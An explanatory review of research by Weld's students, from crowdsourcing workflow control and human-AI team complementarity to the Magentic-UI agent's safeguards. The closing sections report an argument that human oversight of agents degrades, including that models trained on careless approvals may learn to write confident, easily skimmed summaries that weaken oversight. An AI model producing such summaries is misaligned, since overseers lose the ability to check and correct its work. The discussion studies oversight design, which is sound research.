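Jonathan Bragg applied the planning approach to the more complicated job of building a taxonomy. Cascade, a workflow by Lydia Chilton, Weld and others, had crowd workers suggest categories for a collection of items and then vote on which categories fit each item. The results were nearly as good as an expert's but took about six times as much labor.

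*Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2013) introduced Deluge, a system that reduces the number of votes needed from workers. Deluge learns which categories tend to occur together, so a vote that an item is a person makes "actor" more likely and "location" less likely. It then chooses the question whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most.

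They tested Deluge on 100 items and 33 categories, using votes they had collected on Mechanical Turk. It reached about the same accuracy as Cascade's voting rule with 16 votes per item instead of 165. The paper won the best paper award at the 2013 HCOMP conference on crowdsourcing, according to UW CSE's *Best Paper at HCOMP 2013* (2013).

A much simpler rule, which stopped if two workers agreed and otherwise took the majority vote of five, used 69 votes per item. It was more accurate than Cascade, which rejected many correct categories because it required four votes out of five. Reaching the fewest votes still required planning, but some of Cascade's waste came from its badly chosen threshold.

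In a 2015 talk summarizing this line of work, *Planning to Control Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, Weld put the labor savings from automatic control at 30–85%. The savings in published tests vary even more. TurKontrol's live test works out to about 22%, and Deluge's to 90%.

None of these methods helps if the question is unclear. In *Sprout* (2018), Bragg, Mausam and Weld considered that bad answers may be the fault of the person who wrote the instructions. Sprout finds questions on which workers disagree and has other workers judge whether the instructions settle them. If they don't, those workers propose a rule, such as one on whether a toy bird counts as a bird. Sprout groups the proposals with an algorithm adapted from Cascade, and the person in charge rewrites the instructions and picks test questions for future workers.

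Eleven people wrote instructions for two tasks, using Sprout for one and, for the other, a tool that left them to sort the examples on their own. Most preferred Sprout. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, rated the instructions without knowing which tool had produced them. On a task about images of cars, both rated Sprout's instructions an average of 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance. Their ratings showed no difference on a task about travel websites. The study didn't test whether workers who read the new instructions gave better answers, so the evidence for Sprout is mainly that people liked using it.

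### From crowd workflows to LLM chains

By 2023 developers were splitting tasks among LLM calls much as Cascade had split them among people. In an LLM chain, the output of one call feeds the next. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam, Weld and colleagues asked how much of the crowdsourcing research still applied. They surveyed 107 papers, 68 on crowdsourcing and 39 on chains, and rebuilt three crowd workflows with LLMs: Cascade, the text-shortening tool Soylent, and the story-writing system Mechanical Novel.

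The basic structure of crowdsourcing workflows carried over to LLM chains. Crowd workers and LLMs both make more mistakes on long tasks and respond differently when the wording of a request changes slightly. Designers in both fields break the work into steps, collect alternatives and add steps that check earlier ones. LLM calls are faster and cheaper than people, so a designer can include more steps. The three rebuilt workflows also gave users direct control over the result, such as a slider for the length of a shortened text. Crowd raters preferred the chain's stories to ones an LLM wrote from a single prompt, and users could control plot elements more precisely.

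Variety carried over less well. Different people bring different ideas to a story without being asked, but repeated calls to a model vary less usefully, and the LLM version of Mechanical Novel needed explicit steps to produce varied and creative results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warned designers that models have a limited ability to check their own work, and recommended building checks into the structure of the chain.

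Both problems affect the value of a vote. In the invented example, a second "no" was worth buying because the second worker could err independently of the first. If the second vote came from a model that always repeated its first answer, the belief would stay at 57% and the vote would be worthless. Real models fall between these extremes, so a controller needs to estimate how often their errors coincide. The survey covers papers available by August 2023, and models have improved greatly since, so its findings on self-checking may be too pessimistic for current models.

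### Mausam's and Bragg's later work

Mausam has since applied the same reasoning to LLMs. A common technique is to ask an LLM the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023), which he wrote with Pranjal Aggarwal, Aman Madaan and Yiming Yang, improves on this with a method that stops asking once the answers agree strongly enough, so it asks hard questions more times than easy ones. The method needed far fewer calls than the original technique, with almost no loss of accuracy.

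*AutoMix* (2024), by Mausam and many of the same researchers, is even closer to TurKontrol because it applies the 2010 controller's mathematics to models instead of crowd workers. A small, cheap model answers a question and then checks its own answer. Because the check is unreliable, the system treats it as a noisy observation and uses a POMDP to decide whether to call a larger, more expensive model.

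Bragg's recent work has moved further from crowdsourcing. At Ai2 he led AstaBench (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps by acting on software or the web. Its more than 2,400 problems come from scientific research and include finding papers, writing code and analyzing data. AstaBench reports both how well each agent does and what it costs to run, the same two factors that TurKontrol balanced. But it only measures agents, whereas Bragg's crowdsourcing systems modeled workers' reliability and chose their next step.

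## Gagan Bansal: human-AI teams and agents that ask for help

In a crowdsourcing workflow, a second worker's vote is worth paying for only if that worker can catch the first one's mistakes. Gagan Bansal studied the same problem in a team of two, where an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. His goal was complementary performance, which means that the team scores higher than either the person or the AI alone. If $L$ is the average error on a task, the condition is

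$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{AI}}).$$

A team that does better than the person alone but not the AI alone fails this test, because the AI would have done better without the person. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites Bansal's work as part of a shift from testing AI systems in isolation to testing how well people do with them.

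In his thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) credited Weld with teaching him how to choose problems and design experiments. He credited internships and colleagues at Microsoft Research with introducing him to human-AI interaction. Three chapters of the thesis began during those internships, in 2018 and 2019.

### Knowing when the AI is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi, Weld and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin advised them whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and overriding Marvin earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed.

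One player's Marvin failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she stopped trusting its advice about small red circles but kept accepting it about small blue ones. By round 45 she had worked out that color didn't matter, and she made far fewer mistakes after that.

Players earned more when a single simple rule described Marvin's errors and when the objects had fewer features. They did badly when the errors were erratic. In the hardest version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and only about half the players chose the best action after many rounds. Two equally accurate systems could therefore lead to quite different team results. However, the game did not draw on players' own expertise, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players. In related experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate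 update could lower the team's score if the new version failed where people had learned to trust the old one.

A year later the group asked whether developers should give up some accuracy to get a better teammate. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) modeled a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses $\beta$, and solving the problem costs $\lambda$ in effort. If the person is right with probability $a$ when working alone, accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least

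$$a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a person who is always right, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is 75%. An invented example with 100 cases shows why accuracy can mislead:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI is certain and right | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining cases | 60, with 70% confidence and accuracy | 40, with 50% confidence and accuracy |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 80% |
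| Earnings from accepted answers | 40 | 60 |
| Earnings from cases the person solves | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 |
| Team total | 70 | 80 |

System A is more accurate than System B, but its extra accuracy comes in cases where the person ignores it. System B leaves the person less to do.

Training a real classifier this way proved harder. On one artificial dataset, the new method cut the AI's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. The payoff fell on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths. The tests also used simulated users who always behaved rationally. The work shows that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but it does not give developers a reliable way to train a better one.

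### The 2021 experiment on explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight of the many studies that seemed to show that explanations help people spot an AI's failures, which people may struggle to learn to do on their own. In all eight, the AI alone would have outperformed the human-AI team. Explanations had moved people closer to the AI's score, but they could have matched it by always agreeing with the AI.

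The researchers, again including Weld, therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). After screening, each version of each task had about 100 participants. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The rest also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the LSAT answer. On the review tasks, they paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which participants could not reach by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

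On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answers and confidence scores reached 89%, which is complementary performance. When they also saw explanations of the AI's answers, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different. There was still room for improvement, because if the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right about 97% of the time.

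Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. This raised their scores when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, lowered them when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly canceled out.

| Task | AI accuracy | Gain over people alone, with confidence scores | Participants who said they mostly ignored the AI | Effect of explaining the AI's answer when it was wrong |
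|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | About 9% | 23% | Lower scores |
| Book reviews | 84% | 2.2% | 30% | Higher scores |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 20.1% | 11% | Lower scores |

Book reviews were the exception, probably because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. After seeing obvious errors, participants may have learned to discount its advice. The AI was also less useful to them because it was seldom right about the reviews they found hard. A good team therefore needed the person and the AI to make different mistakes as well as have similar scores.

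When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues also showed people an argument for its second most likely answer. People then followed the AI's advice less often in these cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they could reject an answer without knowing the right one. Explanations written by an expert did no better, although participants rated them as more useful.

The participants were not specialists, and the stakes were low. They also saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which a cognitive forcing function could have prevented. The researchers suggested that explanations should inform people about possible errors instead of making the most convincing case for an answer.

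### When the AI is much better than the person

The 2021 result depended on people and the AI being about equally accurate, which is now less common. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person who corrects all five of its errors but wrongly overrides six good answers leaves the team with 94, one fewer than the AI alone. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, so it takes fewer wrong overrides to cancel the benefit of the person's corrections.

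Experiments show the same pattern. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reviews a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives these differences as 0.64 and 0.23 standard deviations, respectively. Teams did relatively well where people outperformed the AI, but where the AI was already better, human involvement often lowered the score, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). In one example, the AI alone scored 73%, the team 69% and people alone 55%.

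People working with AI may also become less attentive. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. In a 2023 study of mammogram readings, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when what they took to be an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The 2021 study's warning about overreliance thus extends to experts and stronger systems, but its finding that human-AI teams outperform either member alone does not.

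A weaker partner can still contribute by knowing something the stronger one doesn't. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) identifies differences in information and ability as sources of complementary performance.

People may also improve with the right help. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that chooses which medical tests a doctor sees. In its example, the doctor gives far too much weight to the most informative of three tests. For the first patient, the error is 0.2525 if the algorithm shows all three tests and 0.0925 if it leaves out the most informative one. But a doctor who learns a test's true weight after using it once makes no further errors when shown all three, while leaving out the most informative test still produces an error of 0.09 for each later patient. By the third patient, showing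 all three has produced less total error. This result is theoretical, and it assumes that the doctor learns and that the algorithm knows what the doctor believes.

### From advice to agents

Someone who gives an AI agent a job usually has information that the agent lacks, starting with what they want. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems in communication between users and agents. Five concern what the agent must tell the user, three concern what the user must tell the agent, and four affect all their communication. Bansal, who was by then at Microsoft, contributed equally to the paper with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Weld.

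One of the general problems is checking the agent's work. An agent that fixes a software bug may miss an unstated requirement, introduce a security hole, remove an unrelated feature or write a fix that takes too long to review. The user has to check both what it did and whether it understood the request. Another general problem is consistency, because a changed web page can lead the agent to act differently even if the underlying model always gives the same output for the same input. Bansal and colleagues based the list on their experience building agents and on earlier research, and did not test solutions.

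A team at Microsoft then built a system for trying some out. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) described it in *Magentic-UI*, which Weld did not co-author. Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype in which a lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. The Orchestrator can also assign a step to the user.

The user and the Orchestrator first plan the task together. The Orchestrator asks about anything unclear and writes a list of steps, which the user can edit and must accept before the agents start. For example, if a user asks for a laptop charger and the plan is to search Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells it can change that step before the agent wastes time.

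During the task, the user can pause the agents, take over their browser and hand it back. The Orchestrator can ask the user for clarification, or for help with something like a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. The developers wanted to interrupt the user as little as possible, so they instructed the Orchestrator to try the other agents first. They had no data on when it should ask, so they settled on the wording of the instructions through informal use. TurKontrol, by contrast, could calculate the value of another worker's vote.

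Action approval is a separate safeguard. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. A click might open a menu or place an order, so an LLM judges whether approval is needed. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner also checked every action for harm before taking it, but it used formal constraints and didn't ask a person.

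At the end, users can check the answer by reviewing the agents' steps and screenshots or asking follow-up questions. They can also run several tasks at once and save successful plans for later.

### What the tests of Magentic-UI found

To measure the value of help, Mozannar and colleagues used 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that may require web browsing, reading files or writing code. An LLM played the user. In one version, the simulated user was GPT-4o, the same model that ran the agents, but it also had a human-written plan for solving each task. Task completion rose from 30.3% without a user to 51.9%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks, though the simulated user also commented on its plans. With a stronger model as the user and no extra information, completion reached 42.6%.

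In 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user supplied one. The simulated user also revealed the answer in up to 6% of tasks. Some of the 21.6-point gain may therefore have come from the user solving the problem rather than the agent using advice well. People score about 92% on GAIA, so the test is not evidence of complementary performance with a real person. It does suggest that a little help can make a weak agent more useful, with much less effort than doing everything by hand.

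The agents were weak even for 2025. By July of that year, the best system had scored 80% on GAIA's test questions, while Magentic-UI scored 42.5% with a newer model, o4-mini. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the size of the gain is out of date. A stronger agent needs less help finding facts, but users still have to tell it their preferences.

Twelve people also tried the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing ticket prices. Nine found it easy to use, but only five said they would want to use it often. They liked editing plans, mostly to add their own preferences, and the safeguards made several comfortable leaving the agents to work in the background. But the system was slow and sometimes ignored changes to the plan. Half the participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted the system to ask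 more questions when a request was vague.

Participants varied in how carefully they checked the agent's work. One reviewed the code and every screenshot. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website for ticket prices but decided to trust it anyway.

Microsoft Research has since released MagenticLite, which it describes as the next generation of Magentic-UI. MagenticLite uses small models and works across the browser and the user's files. Users can still take control at any time, and the agent still pauses for approval before logins and irreversible submissions.

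### The case against relying on human oversight

All these safeguards assume that the user can judge what the agent is doing. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent weakens that ability.

An agent produces plans, actions and reasons faster than anyone can review them. Users who must approve one step after another stop reading what they approve. Because they do less of the work themselves, they also lose practice in the skills they need to spot mistakes, which leaves them poorly prepared for the rare serious failure. If developers train the next model on users' approvals, it may learn from careless ones to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make oversight even worse.

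The argument about attention has good support, including the experiments with recruiters and radiologists. The evidence of lasting skill loss is more mixed, as the experiments on learning with AI showed. Mitchell and colleagues, who call for more research on the question, take much of their evidence about agents from early studies and developers' accounts of their own experience. Magentic-UI's one-hour sessions could reveal inattention but were too short to show a decline in skill.

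They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, so someone needs to follow its plan as it unfolds. They think better explanations and activity logs would help, but that people may not read them closely. They add that explanations can encourage misplaced trust, which the 2021 experiment supports.

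Some of their remedies fit Magentic-UI's rule of interrupting rarely. They would save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment, let software handle routine checks, and group related actions for a single review. Others deliberately give people more to do. Users might record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Employers could plant known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, rotate staff, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the work without AI.

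Magentic-UI's designers treat an interruption mainly as time taken from the user. For Mitchell and colleagues, a well-chosen interruption can also keep the user competent, so an agent that almost never asks for help may let the user's skills decline. The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose have drawbacks. Gajos's group found that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how carefully employees review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance. They suggest combining the measures but haven't tested the combination.

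### Where "human in the loop" came from

Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who watches an automated system and steps in to prevent harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human is the person who must authorize a consequential action. In machine learning, people supply labels and corrections that improve a model. A Magentic-UI user who pauses the agent is in the first role, and one who approves a purchase is in the second.

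The idea therefore did not originate with Weld. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", which Mitchell and colleagues use to explain how automation erodes an operator's skills, appeared in 1983, five years before Weld finished his doctorate. Hoffmann's 2009 system, in which Wikipedia readers corrected extracted facts, belongs to the machine-learning branch. Mitchell and colleagues do cite the 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Weld co-authored, as part of decades of research on designing systems around people's needs.
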